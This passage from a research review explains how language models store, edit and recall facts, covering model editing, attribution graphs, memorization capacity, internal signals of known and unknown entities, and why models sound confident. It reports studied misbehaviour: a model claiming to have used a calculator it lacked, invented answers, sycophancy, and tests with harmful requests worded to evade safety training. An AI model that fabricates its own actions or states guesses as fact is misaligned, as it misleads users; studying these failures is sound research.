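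If a feed-forward layer works as a memory, it should be possible to overwrite an entry. Meng and colleagues built a method for this, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), and used it to move the Space Needle to Paris. They treated the layer's second grid of weights, W, as a device that turns a key k into a value v, so that Wk = v. ROME first computes a key k\* for "Space Needle" by averaging the network's activity over short texts that end in the name. It then searches for a value v\* that would make the model answer "Paris". Finally, it changes the weights:

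Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, so that Ŵk\* = v\*

Λ is proportional to the gap between the new value and the one the layer currently produces. C summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text and steers the change away from them to limit damage to other facts. On a standard set of test questions, 99.8% of ROME's edits to GPT-2 XL produced the new answer.

Causal tracing proved a poor guide to where to edit facts in GPT-J, although it had seemed to find where they were stored. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether edits worked better where tracing located a fact more strongly. They traced 652 facts and found that many seemed to sit outside layers 4 to 9, which ROME and its successor MEMIT usually edit. ROME still scored above 96% on average at every layer they tried except the last. At layer 6, the default, edits were slightly less successful where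 tracing gave a stronger signal (correlation −0.13). The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%.

Successfully editing a fact at one spot in a network doesn't prove that the old fact was stored there, because a strong enough signal at one layer can override what the other layers contribute.

Later tests also found that edits were less reliable than early results suggested. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) edited models to correct answers they had got wrong, then let them answer normally. In Llama 2, six methods succeeded 38.5% of the time on average, against about 96% in earlier reports. ROME, one of the six, succeeded 58.5% of the time. The earlier figures were higher partly because those tests supplied the correct answer token by token while the model was answering. If the answer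 was "Horacio Coppola", the test gave the model "Horacio" before checking for "Coppola", even if the model would have started with another name. When Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits in a row, average success fell to about 10%.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested edited models on negated prompts in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*. After an edit that changed the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English, a model would complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English", as intended, but it also tended to give "English" when the prompt ended in "is not". On one dataset, Llama 3 models edited with MEMIT gave the new answer to 98.2% of the plain prompts and 69.4% of the negated ones. On another, the figures were 95.5% and 87.0%. Liu and colleagues describe this as a collapse on all four of their datasets, which is too strong for one of them, where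 the figures were 77.5% and 6.2%. But edited models also did badly when asked whether the new statement was true or false. In Qwen2.5, MEMIT's success on the first dataset fell from 93.4% to 37.3% when the question was put this way. Many edits seem to tie a name to a word without changing the other answers that should follow from the new fact.

The older methods still had trouble with long runs of edits in September 2026. In *ALOE* (2026), ROME and MEMIT lost almost all their success on a common set of test facts in two Llama models after sequences of up to 1,301 edits. The paper's new method gave the edited answer 95.5% to 99.9% of the time across three models and three benchmarks. Those rates measure exact answers to the edited question, so they don't address the objection about negation.

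### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Some questions require a model to combine two facts. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, March 2025), from Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, describes a method for following the intermediate steps. Single neurons are hard to interpret because they usually respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers trained a replacement for a model's feed-forward layers, built from features. A feature is a pattern of activity that stands for a recognisable concept, such as Texas or basketball.

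For a given prompt, the method produces a diagram called an attribution graph. Most of its points are features, and its arrows show how strongly each point strengthened or weakened later features or the answer. A full graph can have millions of arrows, so software removes the less important ones and researchers group similar features by hand. They then check the explanation by suppressing or boosting features in the original model.

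*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. The model completed the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have memorised a similar sentence, or it could have combined the facts that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin.

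The graph contained two routes from Dallas to Austin. In one, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features that promote naming a capital to raise the probability of "Austin". The other connected Dallas to Austin more directly, without passing through Texas.

To test whether the model reached its answer through Texas, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Dallas features. This weakened the Texas features, and the model named other state capitals. They also used a prompt about Oakland to find the California features, then activated those on the Dallas prompt while suppressing the Texas ones. The model answered "Sacramento". The prompt still contained the word "Dallas", so this is good evidence that the answer depended on an intermediate step about the state, which neither the prompt nor the answer names.

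Ameisen and colleagues found a similar mixture of routes when a small 18-layer model completed "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball", at a probability of 65%. One route started from "plays" and "sport" and promoted sports in general, including football. Another started from the name, promoted basketball and suppressed football. If the name had contributed little, the general route would still have favoured some sport, so a model can produce the right kind of answer without having the fact. Features that respond to familiar names partly determine whether other parts of the network can suppress such an answer.

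Attribution graphs have serious limits. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are ones that worked. The replacement model only approximates the original. For the 18-layer model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on only half of a set of test prompts. The researchers close the gap on each prompt by adding correction terms that they can't interpret. The method also takes the attention patterns as given, so it can show what information moved from one token to another but not why it moved. This is a large omission for factual recall, where attention often selects the answer.

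Other groups can now test the approach. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (May 2025) announced free software for making the graphs for models whose weights are public. Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI and two other organisations have since published replications and extensions on Neuronpedia, the website that hosts the interactive graphs.

### How much fits

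Researchers can also estimate how many facts a network stores without locating them. Allen-Zhu and Li invented up to 20 million people and gave each a birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and place of work. Because the details were random, a model couldn't infer a person's university from their name and had to store it.

One study measured the biographical knowledge stored in models in bits, where one bit is the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. Each birth date had 12 × 28 × 200 = 67,200 possible values, so it took about 16 bits. A whole biography took about 47 bits, not counting the name. After enough training, models of many sizes stored about 2 bits per weight, so one biography used the capacity of roughly 24 weights. This figure is an average, and no particular set of 24 weights holds one person's biography.

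At two bits per weight, a model with 7 billion weights could store 14 billion bits. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that this is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. Those sources total about 20.5 billion words, and it is hard to check how many bits of knowledge they contain.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, reported a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per weight. They measured how much small GPT-style models stored when trained on random sequences of tokens, which contain no facts or patterns to learn. For example, a record of 100 fair coin tosses contains 100 bits, and an untrained guesser gives it a probability of 1 in 2¹⁰⁰. If a trained model gives it a probability of 1 in 2¹⁰, only 10 bits of uncertainty remain, so the model has stored 90. They added up the stored bits for larger and larger datasets until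 the total stopped rising. Using 32 bits instead of 16 for each weight increased the capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) calls the 3.6 figure a refinement of the earlier 2. But one experiment measured facts about named people and the other measured meaningless strings, so both figures could be right. The result also depends on the network and how researchers train it. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed the approach of Morris and colleagues with another family of small transformers and got about 0.8 bits per weight. Applied to a model with 8 billion weights, the estimates give:

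| What the models stored | Bits per weight | Total for 8 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Random strings, GPT-style models | 3.6 | 3.6 GB |
| Invented biographies, each fact seen 1,000 times | 2 | 2 GB |
| Invented biographies, each fact seen 100 times | 1 | 1 GB |
| Random data, another family of small transformers | 0.8 | 0.8 GB |

At the highest estimate, 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters can hold 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. Meta trained a Llama 3 model of this size on 15 trillion tokens. At roughly four bytes per token, that is about 60 terabytes of text, almost 17,000 times as much as the weights could hold. Morris and colleagues put the training text at about 7 terabytes. That would be less than half a byte per token, which seems too low for plain text. Even at that size, the text would be nearly 2,000 times as much as the weights could hold.

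These ratios exaggerate the loss, because ordinary text is repetitive and so contains much less information than its file size suggests. They also rely on measurements from models much smaller than this one, which has billions of weights. Still, a model of this size can't keep most of its training text word for word. Morris and colleagues found that models trained on real text memorise individual passages until their capacity runs out, then rely more on general patterns. These patterns help with far more passages than a rare fact does.

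Larger models can store more facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues (2024) that a model would need about 1 trillion weights and 100 passes through the data to memorise every fact in Wikidata, a public database of structured facts.

### Why a fact may not come back

The learner that Kalai and colleagues describe in their proof memorises an answer after seeing it once. Real networks usually need much more repetition. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, models stored 2 bits per weight when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, but only 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. (An appearance could be a new wording of the same fact, so 1,000 appearances didn't require 1,000 passes through the same text.)

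Junk text in the training data reduced capacity further. When it made up seven out of every eight training tokens, capacity for useful facts that appeared 100 times fell by a factor of 20. Even when the useful facts appeared 1,000 times among the junk, capacity was still 1.3 times lower than with 100 appearances and no junk. Putting a special marker in front of the useful text, similar to adding "wikipedia.org" to every Wikipedia paragraph, reduced the 20-fold loss to a twofold one.

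This may help explain why models invent references even though the titles of real works usually appear too often in the training data to count as singletons. In these experiments, storage was poor even at 100 appearances, and a title might appear only a dozen times. The network could learn what such titles look like and which words suit the author's field without reliably storing the title itself.

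Varied phrasing matters as well as repetition. In an earlier part of the same series, Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on one fixed biography per person, then trained them to answer questions about half of the people. The models could reproduce the biographies, but they correctly answered fewer than 10% of questions about the other half. When the training data included several versions of each biography, with different wording and sentence order, accuracy rose above 90%. A fact that a model has seen in only one form can be in the weights and still be unavailable to a user who asks about it. Edited facts have a similar weakness. On one dataset, Yang and colleagues found that the editing methods they tested succeeded 96.5% of the time on the exact wording of the edit but 40.5% on a paraphrase, even under the lenient scoring rules of earlier tests.

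Whether a model can recall a fact also depends on the order in which its training text stated it. For *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-3 on invented statements that gave a description and then a name, such as a sentence identifying the composer of a fictional work. The model could supply the name from the description about 97% of the time, but almost never the description from the name. They found a similar gap for real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. It could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but often failed to name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. These percentages are for models from 2023. The problem affects facts held in the weights, and a model can usually reverse a statement that is in its context.

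Next-token training accounts for much of models' difficulty in recalling facts in reverse. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) explains that when a model trains on "A is B", the loss directly rewards predicting B from a context that contains A, but doesn't directly reward predicting A from B. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves that if a simplified transformer trains only on the forward statements, it is no more likely to give the right answer to a reversed question than any particular wrong answer.

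So the order in which a model predicts tokens affects this error, whereas the singleton bound holds for any order. Training a model to restore words hidden anywhere in a sentence can reduce the error. Diffusion language models that train this way are less prone to it.

But such training doesn't seem to give the model a single fact that works in both directions. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) compared several kinds of training on four reversal benchmarks. Models could answer reversed questions only if training had required them to predict the person or thing named first. Inside the networks, the two directions looked more like separate entries than one shared fact. Similarly, when Meng and colleagues edited GPT, they found that changing the city it gives for a landmark doesn't change the landmark it gives for the city, which needs a separate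 edit.

### Text that comes back whole

Models sometimes reproduce their training text word for word, most often passages that appear in it many times, such as famous speeches, software licences and well-known poems. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini and colleagues (2023) gave models the start of passages from their training data and checked whether the models continued them exactly. They estimated that GPT-J had memorised at least 1% of its training set in this sense. Models reproduced more when they were larger, when the prompt was longer, and when the passage appeared more often in the training data.

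A model reproduces a memorized passage by predicting one token at a time, since its weights don't contain the passage as readable text. This works only if nearly every prediction is almost certain. If each correct token has a probability of 0.99, the model reproduces a 100-token passage in full about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). At 0.999, it does so about 90% of the time. Probabilities can get that high when a passage is repeated many times in training. If the model has learned a passage less well, it may start correctly and then drift into text that only resembles the original.

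A model can reproduce a training text exactly without having memorised it. Morris and colleagues give the example of a text that states the value of 2¹⁰⁰, a 31-digit number that a model could calculate without having stored it. They therefore count a passage as memorised only to the extent that the model predicts it better than a reference model of the general patterns in the data does. As training sets grow, a model has less capacity for each passage. Morris and colleagues predict that most modern language models have trained on too much text for anyone to tell reliably, from the model alone, whether an average passage was part of it.

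## Whether a model can tell what it knows

A model that can't recall a fact could still avoid an error if an internal signal indicated the gap and made it more likely to answer "I don't know". Some critics argue that a language model can't do this because a system trained only on text is indifferent to truth and produces correct and false answers in the same way. Researchers can test part of this claim by comparing a model's internal activity when it answers correctly with its activity when it makes something up.

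### The case that models are indifferent to truth

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) contains the best-known version of the argument. Bender and colleagues argue that a language pairs forms, such as written words, with meanings, and that the training data contain only the forms. People in conversation also share common ground, want to communicate something and keep track of what the other person has in mind. A model's training includes none of this, so its text isn't grounded in an intention to communicate or a "model of the world". It seems coherent because readers interpret any fluent text as if someone meant something by it. They call a language model a "stochastic parrot" ("stochastic" means random), a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to how those forms combine in its training data. They were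 writing about models up to GPT-3, but the argument doesn't depend on size, since a larger training set only adds more form.

In 2024 three philosophers at the University of Glasgow, Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, put the charge more bluntly in a paper called "ChatGPT is bullshit". They took the word from Harry Frankfurt's essay "On Bullshit". Language Log's blog post about the paper, also called *ChatGPT is bullshit*, quotes Frankfurt's definition. A lie misrepresents the facts or the speaker's beliefs about them, whereas bullshit need not be false but misrepresents what the speaker is up to. For example, a student who writes an exam essay on a novel without having opened it may write some true sentences, but writes all of them to sound like someone who has read the book.

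The three philosophers think ChatGPT is always in the student's position, because it can't be concerned with truth and its developers designed it to produce text that looks like a statement of fact. They object to the word "hallucination" because it suggests that something went wrong when the answer was false, although the program works the same way when the answer is true.

Hicks, Humphries and Slater call a text "soft" bullshit if whatever produced it had no concern for its truth, and "hard" bullshit only if there was also an intention to mislead the audience about this. Their main charge is that chatbots produce soft bullshit, so they can make it without claiming that chatbots have intentions, which one might think bullshitting requires, as lying does. In *Correction* (2024), a notice that fixes some cross-references in their paper, they repeat that they are not confident that chatbots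 have any intentions.

Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, accepts that language models can bullshit but argues that they need not, given appropriate guardrails. The tendency depends on the particular model's makeup, as it does with human speakers. Philosophers have proposed other definitions of bullshit, including speaking without adequate evidence. Under that definition, it matters a great deal whether a model responds differently to facts it has learned and facts it hasn't.

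Researchers can test whether anything inside a language model distinguishes a fact it has learned from one it is inventing, although no measurement will settle whether a program can care about truth. A model could register this difference without caring about truth, just as a smoke alarm responds differently to smoke and clean air without caring about fires. If researchers found such a difference, the philosophical argument could survive, but it would have less practical force because developers could use the difference to reduce errors.

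Next-token training gives a reason to expect a model's internal activity to differ between familiar and unfamiliar names. To keep its loss low, the model has to put most of its probability on one date when a sentence is about Einstein's birthday, and spread it over the whole year when the sentence is about the birthday of someone absent from its training data. It can't do both if it processes the two names identically.

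### Familiar and unfamiliar names in Claude

Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku handles this difference. In a chat, they asked it which sport Michael Batkin, an invented person, plays. The model replied that it could not find a definitive record of a sports figure with that name.

The question activated features that promote naming a sport, as it would have for any name. But another group of features, which Lindsey and colleagues labelled "can't answer", promoted the opening words of an apology and had a stronger effect on the output. The "can't answer" features appear to be on by default, because they are activated by features that respond to almost any exchange between a user and an assistant. The model's default is therefore to decline, whatever the question. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen this tendency, and they also seem to be active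 whenever a name comes up, unless something suppresses them.

When the question was about a familiar name, Michael Jordan, features specific to Jordan activated a group of "known entity" and "known answer" features, which inhibited the "can't answer" features. The model then answered "Basketball". On this account, the model declines unless it detects something familiar, so it doesn't need to detect that it is ignorant.

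Lindsey and colleagues tested this by artificially activating the "known answer" features while the model processed the question about Batkin. The model named a sport, apparently at random, instead of apologising; one of its answers was chess. When they suppressed the same features in the question about Jordan, the model sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

Unexpectedly, activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan. The researchers also had to push features well beyond their normal activity levels to get interesting effects, which suggests that they had found only part of the mechanism.

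The same mechanism can let errors through. Asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not co-write. Asked about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher who worked on the study, the model declined to name a paper. Several of the "known entity" and "known answer" features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined the Karpathy question too.

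These features seem to have responded to Karpathy's name, although the model couldn't recall the detail in question. If this is typical, false answers should be especially common for obscure details about well-known people, because the name is familiar enough to switch off the default. A single case can't show how common this is, but it helps explain invented references, which the singleton rate explains poorly. A network may store a paper's title badly and still respond strongly to its authors' names.

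Lindsey and colleagues use Frankfurt's term "bullshit" for another of their examples. When a problem required the cosine of 23,423, the model wrote that it had used a calculator, which it didn't have, and the graph showed no sign of a real calculation. When a problem required the square root of 0.64, the graph showed the model working out the square root of 64. Their method is incomplete and could have missed a calculation in the cosine problem. Still, the term seems to describe the cosine answer fairly and the square root answer poorly, even though the same model produced both by predicting tokens.

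### A signal that comes from pretraining

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found similar features in two of Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2 billion and 9 billion weights, and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and tested each model on details about them. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two details right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and dropped the rest. They looked for features that were active at the end of known names but not unknown ones, or the other way round.

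The most general features worked for all four categories and lay in the middle layers of the network. In the smaller Gemma model, one known-entity feature responded to *12 Angry Men* and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", while an unknown-entity feature responded to "20 Angry Men", "Turquoise Submarine" and the misspelt "Michael Joordan". Ferrando and colleagues also tested the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. As expected, the unknown-entity features were active more often on these titles and the known-entity features less often.

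They then changed the strength of these features while a chat version of the model answered 100 questions about unknown entities. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature made the smaller Gemma model decline almost every question. Altering the weights so that no part of the network could produce this feature made it decline far less often. Strengthening the known-entity feature reduced refusals only slightly overall, but in one example it made the model invent an answer about Wilson Brown, a non-existent basketball player, instead of declining. The effects were weaker in the two larger models. The changes were also large, about twice the size of the network's normal activity in those layers, so they don't show how much the features matter in ordinary use.

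Ferrando and colleagues found these features, which separate known names from unknown ones, in the base model, before any post-training. Because the same features affected refusals in the chat model, the researchers suggest that post-training connected these existing features to replies such as "I don't have access to that information".

The signal also affects recall. Geva and colleagues showed that attention extracts an answer from the numbers at the end of the subject's name. In the Gemma models, the attention components that do this gave more weight to known names than to unknown ones. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature reduced the weight they gave even to a known name. An unfamiliar name can therefore make the model both more likely to decline and less able to retrieve whatever it has stored.

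But strengthening the features only slightly changed the model's answer when the researchers asked whether it was sure it knew an entity. It leaned towards "Yes" even for unknown ones.

### Neurons that predict false answers

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, looked for signs of error in individual neurons. A neuron here is one of the pattern detectors in a feed-forward layer, together with the numbers it adds when its pattern matches. They asked each model questions from TriviaQA, a collection of general-knowledge questions, and sampled ten answers to each. They kept 1,000 questions that the model always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong without declining. Then they measured how much each neuron contributed at the tokens that contained the answer:

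contribution of neuron j = ‖hⱼ‖ / ‖h‖

Here hⱼ is the list of numbers that the neuron adds, h is what the whole layer adds, and the double bars stand for the size of each. Gao and colleagues trained a simple classifier to recognise false answers from these contributions. A penalty on the classifier's weights pushed most of them to zero, so it used only the most informative neurons. They used the name "H-neurons" for those that pointed towards a false answer. These made up less than 0.1% of the neurons in every model, and about 1 in 100,000 in some.

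On TriviaQA, classifiers using the selected neurons judged 70% to 84% of answers correctly across six models. Classifiers using the same number of randomly chosen neurons managed 56% to 68%, and a coin toss would get 50%. The researchers also tested the classifiers on questions about invented things, such as who manufactures the medicine "volor pri octacap":

| Model | TriviaQA, random neurons | TriviaQA, selected neurons | Invented things, random neurons | Invented things, selected neurons |
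|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 61.7% | 78.4% | 80.9% | 91.1% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 61.1% | 81.0% | 57.4% | 86.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.0% | 76.9% | 56.9% | 71.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 65.2% | 83.6% | 58.2% | 95.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.1% | 70.1% | 50.6% | 43.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68.4% | 82.7% | 69.6% | 96.7% |

Gao and colleagues call these results robust, which is fair for most of the models but not for Llama 3.1 8B. On invented things, the classifier for that model scored below chance and below the classifier that used random neurons. With Mistral 7B, random neurons reached 80.9% on invented things, so selecting the neurons accounts for only 10.2 points of the 91.1%.

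Later work suggests that the signal is spread over many neurons, and that a small set can pick up enough of it to be useful. *NeuroActiSep* (Derogar Odolou, Nazari and Salehi, 2026) ranked the neurons of three models with 7 or 8 billion weights by how differently they behaved before true and false answers. Classifiers that used the top-ranked neurons did about as well as classifiers that used the network's general activity. In larger sets, randomly chosen neurons were competitive too. Careful selection helped mainly when the set was very small, as in the H-neurons study.

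To find out what the H-neurons do, Gao and colleagues multiplied their activity by factors from 0 to 3 and gave the models four kinds of test:

- questions with a false premise, such as one about cats' feathers
- prompts that contained false information
- a challenge to a correct answer ("I don't think that's right. Are you sure?")
- harmful requests, worded to get round safety training

The models generally went along with the user more often when the neurons were stronger and less often when they were weaker, with some exceptions. Gemma 3 4B, for example, gave in to challenges more often at first as the neurons were strengthened, and then less often. Gao and colleagues concluded that the neurons encode a general tendency to satisfy requests at the expense of truth or safety, which they call "over-compliance". On this view, inventing an answer is one way of complying with a question.

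This is an interesting idea, but the tests don't establish it. Following false information in a prompt is odd to count as over-compliance, since people who paste a document into a chat usually want an answer based on it. Several kinds of behaviour can also change together under a strong artificial intervention without having a common cause in normal use. By contrast, in *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) grouped the features of models such as Gemma 2 2B into 270 clusters and report that hallucination, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and failures to refuse correspond to distinct disruptions inside the network. The two studies used different methods, so they don't contradict each other outright, but it would be premature to treat false answers as simply a form of over-compliance.

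Gao and colleagues also applied their classifiers, without retraining, to the base versions of the six models. They measured performance with AUROC, the probability that a classifier rates a randomly chosen false answer as more likely to be false than a randomly chosen true one. The classifiers scored well above the 0.5 expected from guessing for all six base models, and above 0.86 for the two Mistral models on TriviaQA. In most of the models, post-training changed the H-neurons less than it changed other neurons.

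This is good evidence that the neurons took on their role during pretraining. Gao and colleagues go further and attribute that role to next-token prediction, because it rewards fluent continuations whether or not they are true. They may be right, but all six models learned by predicting the next token, so the experiment could not test whether a different training objective would produce the same neurons.

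### Reading truth from a model's activity

A broader approach is to train a probe, a small classifier that reads the network's activity at one layer and one token. Most truth probes are linear:

p(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here h is the list of numbers that the network holds for that token, w gives each of those numbers a weight, and b is a constant. Researchers collect a model's answers, label each one right or wrong, and adjust w and b, but not the model itself, until the formula predicts the labels as well as possible. If the weighted sum in the exponent is 0, the probe gives the answer a 50% chance of being correct. If the sum is 2, the chance is 88%. Because the labels come from the researchers, a successful probe shows that h contains information about correctness, but not that the model uses it.

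In early work with Meta's LLaMA models, Duan, Yang and Tam (2024), in *Do LLMs Know about Hallucination?*, found that internal activity differed between genuine and fabricated answers. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, found that how well a probe works depends heavily on which token it reads. In a reply that begins "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", the best token to read is "Hartford", but most earlier studies had used the last token of the reply or of the question. On TriviaQA answers from a 7-billion-weight Mistral chat model, a probe had an AUROC of 0.71 at the last token and 0.85 at the answer itself. The best method that used only output-token probabilities reached 0.75. Single features can also carry some of this information. Ferrando and colleagues found one in a small Gemma chat model that separated right from wrong answers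 with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, it responds to statements that something is undisclosed or still under investigation.

Orgad and colleagues then sampled 30 answers to each question and used their probe to select the one it rated most likely to be correct. They compared this choice with the model's default answer, a random pick and the most frequent answer. The probe added little when the model was usually right. It helped most when the model usually gave a wrong answer or gave widely varying answers without favoring the right one. For some of these groups of questions, accuracy rose by 30 to 40 percentage points.

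So a model can repeatedly give a wrong answer even though its internal activity favours the right answer when the model does produce it. Orgad and colleagues suggest that mechanisms which favour likely text may override those which favour true text, but they didn't test this. The probe could only succeed if the right answer was among the 30 answers, so the experiment doesn't show that the model could have found it unaided. The four models in the study, from the Mistral and Llama 3 families, are also small and by now old.

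### Truth, or something that goes with it

A probe learns whatever distinguishes the answers labelled right from those labelled wrong, which may not be truth. The philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann are among the critics who ask whether probes find truth or only something correlated with it. For example, a probe trained on statements about capital cities could do very well by responding only to how common each statement is, because people write the true ones most often. It would then also rate the false claim "goldfish have a three-second memory" as true, because people often repeat it.

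One way to check whether a model has a general signal for truth is to train a probe on one kind of task and test it on another. Orgad and colleagues did this with ten datasets that covered trivia, mathematics, common-sense reasoning and the sentiment of film reviews. Most of the probes did better than chance on tasks they hadn't been trained on, but the probabilities of the output tokens alone gave results about as good, so the probes had seldom learned anything extra that transferred. They did transfer between tasks that need similar skills, such as two sets of trivia questions. Orgad and colleagues concluded that models have several signals, each tied to a skill, and no universal one for truth, which would make a general lie detector harder to build.

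But the critics' explanation can't account for how the probe chose between 30 answers to the same question, because the question was equally familiar in every case. The probe may still have responded to how familiar each answer was, or to how well the answer fitted the question.

Probes can also predict errors before the model has written anything. Orgad and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.76 on TriviaQA at the end of the question, and Derogar Odolou and colleagues took all their readings at the last token of the prompt. Since the model has not yet made a statement that could be true or false, these probes must be detecting something closer to whether it can answer correctly. The features for known and unknown names seem to represent this too.

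If so, probes should be worse at detecting errors that a model has learned thoroughly. There is some evidence for this from Orgad and colleagues, who trained further probes to recognise different kinds of error from the model's activity. The AUROC was 0.84 to 0.90 for questions on which the model gave many different answers, but only 0.59 to 0.67 for questions on which it kept giving the same wrong answer. A popular misconception is likely to produce the same wrong answer each time, and the model's activity may then look much as it does when the model knows the answer.

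A signal that only correlates with truth may be good enough to catch errors. Banks can use unusual spending to detect fraud, even though most unusual spending is honest. But a developer who relied on a probe would need to test it on the kind of question users ask, because a probe that works on one kind could fail without warning on another.

### Why a model can have the signal and still guess

Derogar Odolou and colleagues tested three chat models on 10,000 TriviaQA questions. Each model gave between 2,254 and 3,367 false answers and declined to answer only 88 to 218 times, even though its activity at the end of the prompt contained information about which answers would be wrong. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the counts are weak evidence about current assistants, but they show that a model can have a signal that its answer will be wrong and still rarely decline to answer.

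Next-token training explains this gap fairly well. As with unseen birthdays, the loss rewards spreading probability across plausible answers and does little to reward saying "I don't know". Pretraining therefore teaches the model to use a signal of unfamiliarity to improve its guesses rather than to abstain.

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", without the formatting that marks a chat. The model continued with "Pickleball" and explained that this is a paddle sport combining elements of tennis, badminton and table tennis. When they asked about Batkin in a chat, the same post-trained model apologised instead of naming a sport. The chat format activates the "can't answer" features, and the researchers attribute the apology to post-training, which taught the model to avoid such guesses when it writes as the assistant.

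## What "confident" means for a language model

When Claude 3.5 Haiku continued the sentence about Michael Batkin with "Pickleball", its wording gave no sign that this was a guess. Most people would call that answer confident, but "confident" can refer to the probability a model gives its answer, how sure it says it is when asked, or the assured tone of its prose, and these often don't match.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for the birthday of a little-known chemist ten times, each time in a new conversation. It answers 3 March three times, 19 July twice, and five other dates once each. It states each date flatly, as in "She was born on 3 March." When asked how sure it is, it says 95%. The tone and the stated figure both suggest near certainty, but the ten replies suggest that the model gives its most common answer a probability of only about 30%.

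### Where the assured tone comes from

A model can write a sentence that sounds certain about a date without giving that date a high probability. In "She was born on 3 March", the words around the date are easy to predict, so nearly all of the uncertainty is in the tokens of the date. Once the software has sampled a date, the sentence doesn't show the alternatives.

Encyclopedias and obituaries in the training text give dates without hedging because their writers have looked them up, and a writer who can't find a date usually leaves it out. A model that imitates such prose therefore learns to give dates without hedging, even when they are guesses.

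In *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) counted expressions of uncertainty in several collections of text and found that their frequency depends heavily on the kind of text. They also tested five commercial language models and found that the models' use of these expressions changed with the subject and the conversation. The models could have learned the conventions of different kinds of writing, which would explain these changes, but other explanations are possible.

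Human hedging is a loose guide to probability. People hedge to be polite, and more so with a manager or a teacher than with an equal. In studies that Ulmer and colleagues review, people used and understood the word "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%. A model that learns to hedge from human writing will learn these habits too. In the five commercial models, the match between correctness and words that strengthened or weakened a claim ranged from perfect to reversed, with stronger wording on answers that were less likely to be correct.

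Ulmer and colleagues also describe a March 2025 test in which the *Columbia Journalism Review* gave chatbots snippets of news articles and asked for details such as the headline, date and publisher. ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time. It used phrases such as "it's possible" in only 7.5% of its replies and never declined to answer.

Post-training probably adds to the effect. If raters prefer answers that sound sure, preference training will make such answers more probable. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) suggest this as a reason the confidence chatbots report might rise during training on human ratings. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) cites earlier studies, including one by Leng and colleagues (2025), which found that such training can further inflate stated confidence and that post-trained models are often more overconfident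 than their base models. It is plausible that raters also shaped the tone of ordinary replies, but the evidence for this is less direct because most of it is about the confidence models state.

### The probabilities of base models

Researchers first measured calibration mostly on multiple-choice questions, because the answer is a single token (A, B, C or D) whose probability is easy to read. Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic did this in "Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" (2022). They and others found that larger base models were better calibrated on such questions.

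OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 compared the probabilities the model assigned to its answers on multiple-choice questions with its accuracy, before and after post-training. The base model's probabilities closely matched its accuracy, but the post-trained model's matched less well. This was early evidence that overconfidence can arise after next-token training has finished.

Confidence is harder to measure on open-ended questions. A model asked for the capital of France might write "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". The probability of each string depends partly on the phrasing, so a model could be certain about the city and still give each string a low probability.

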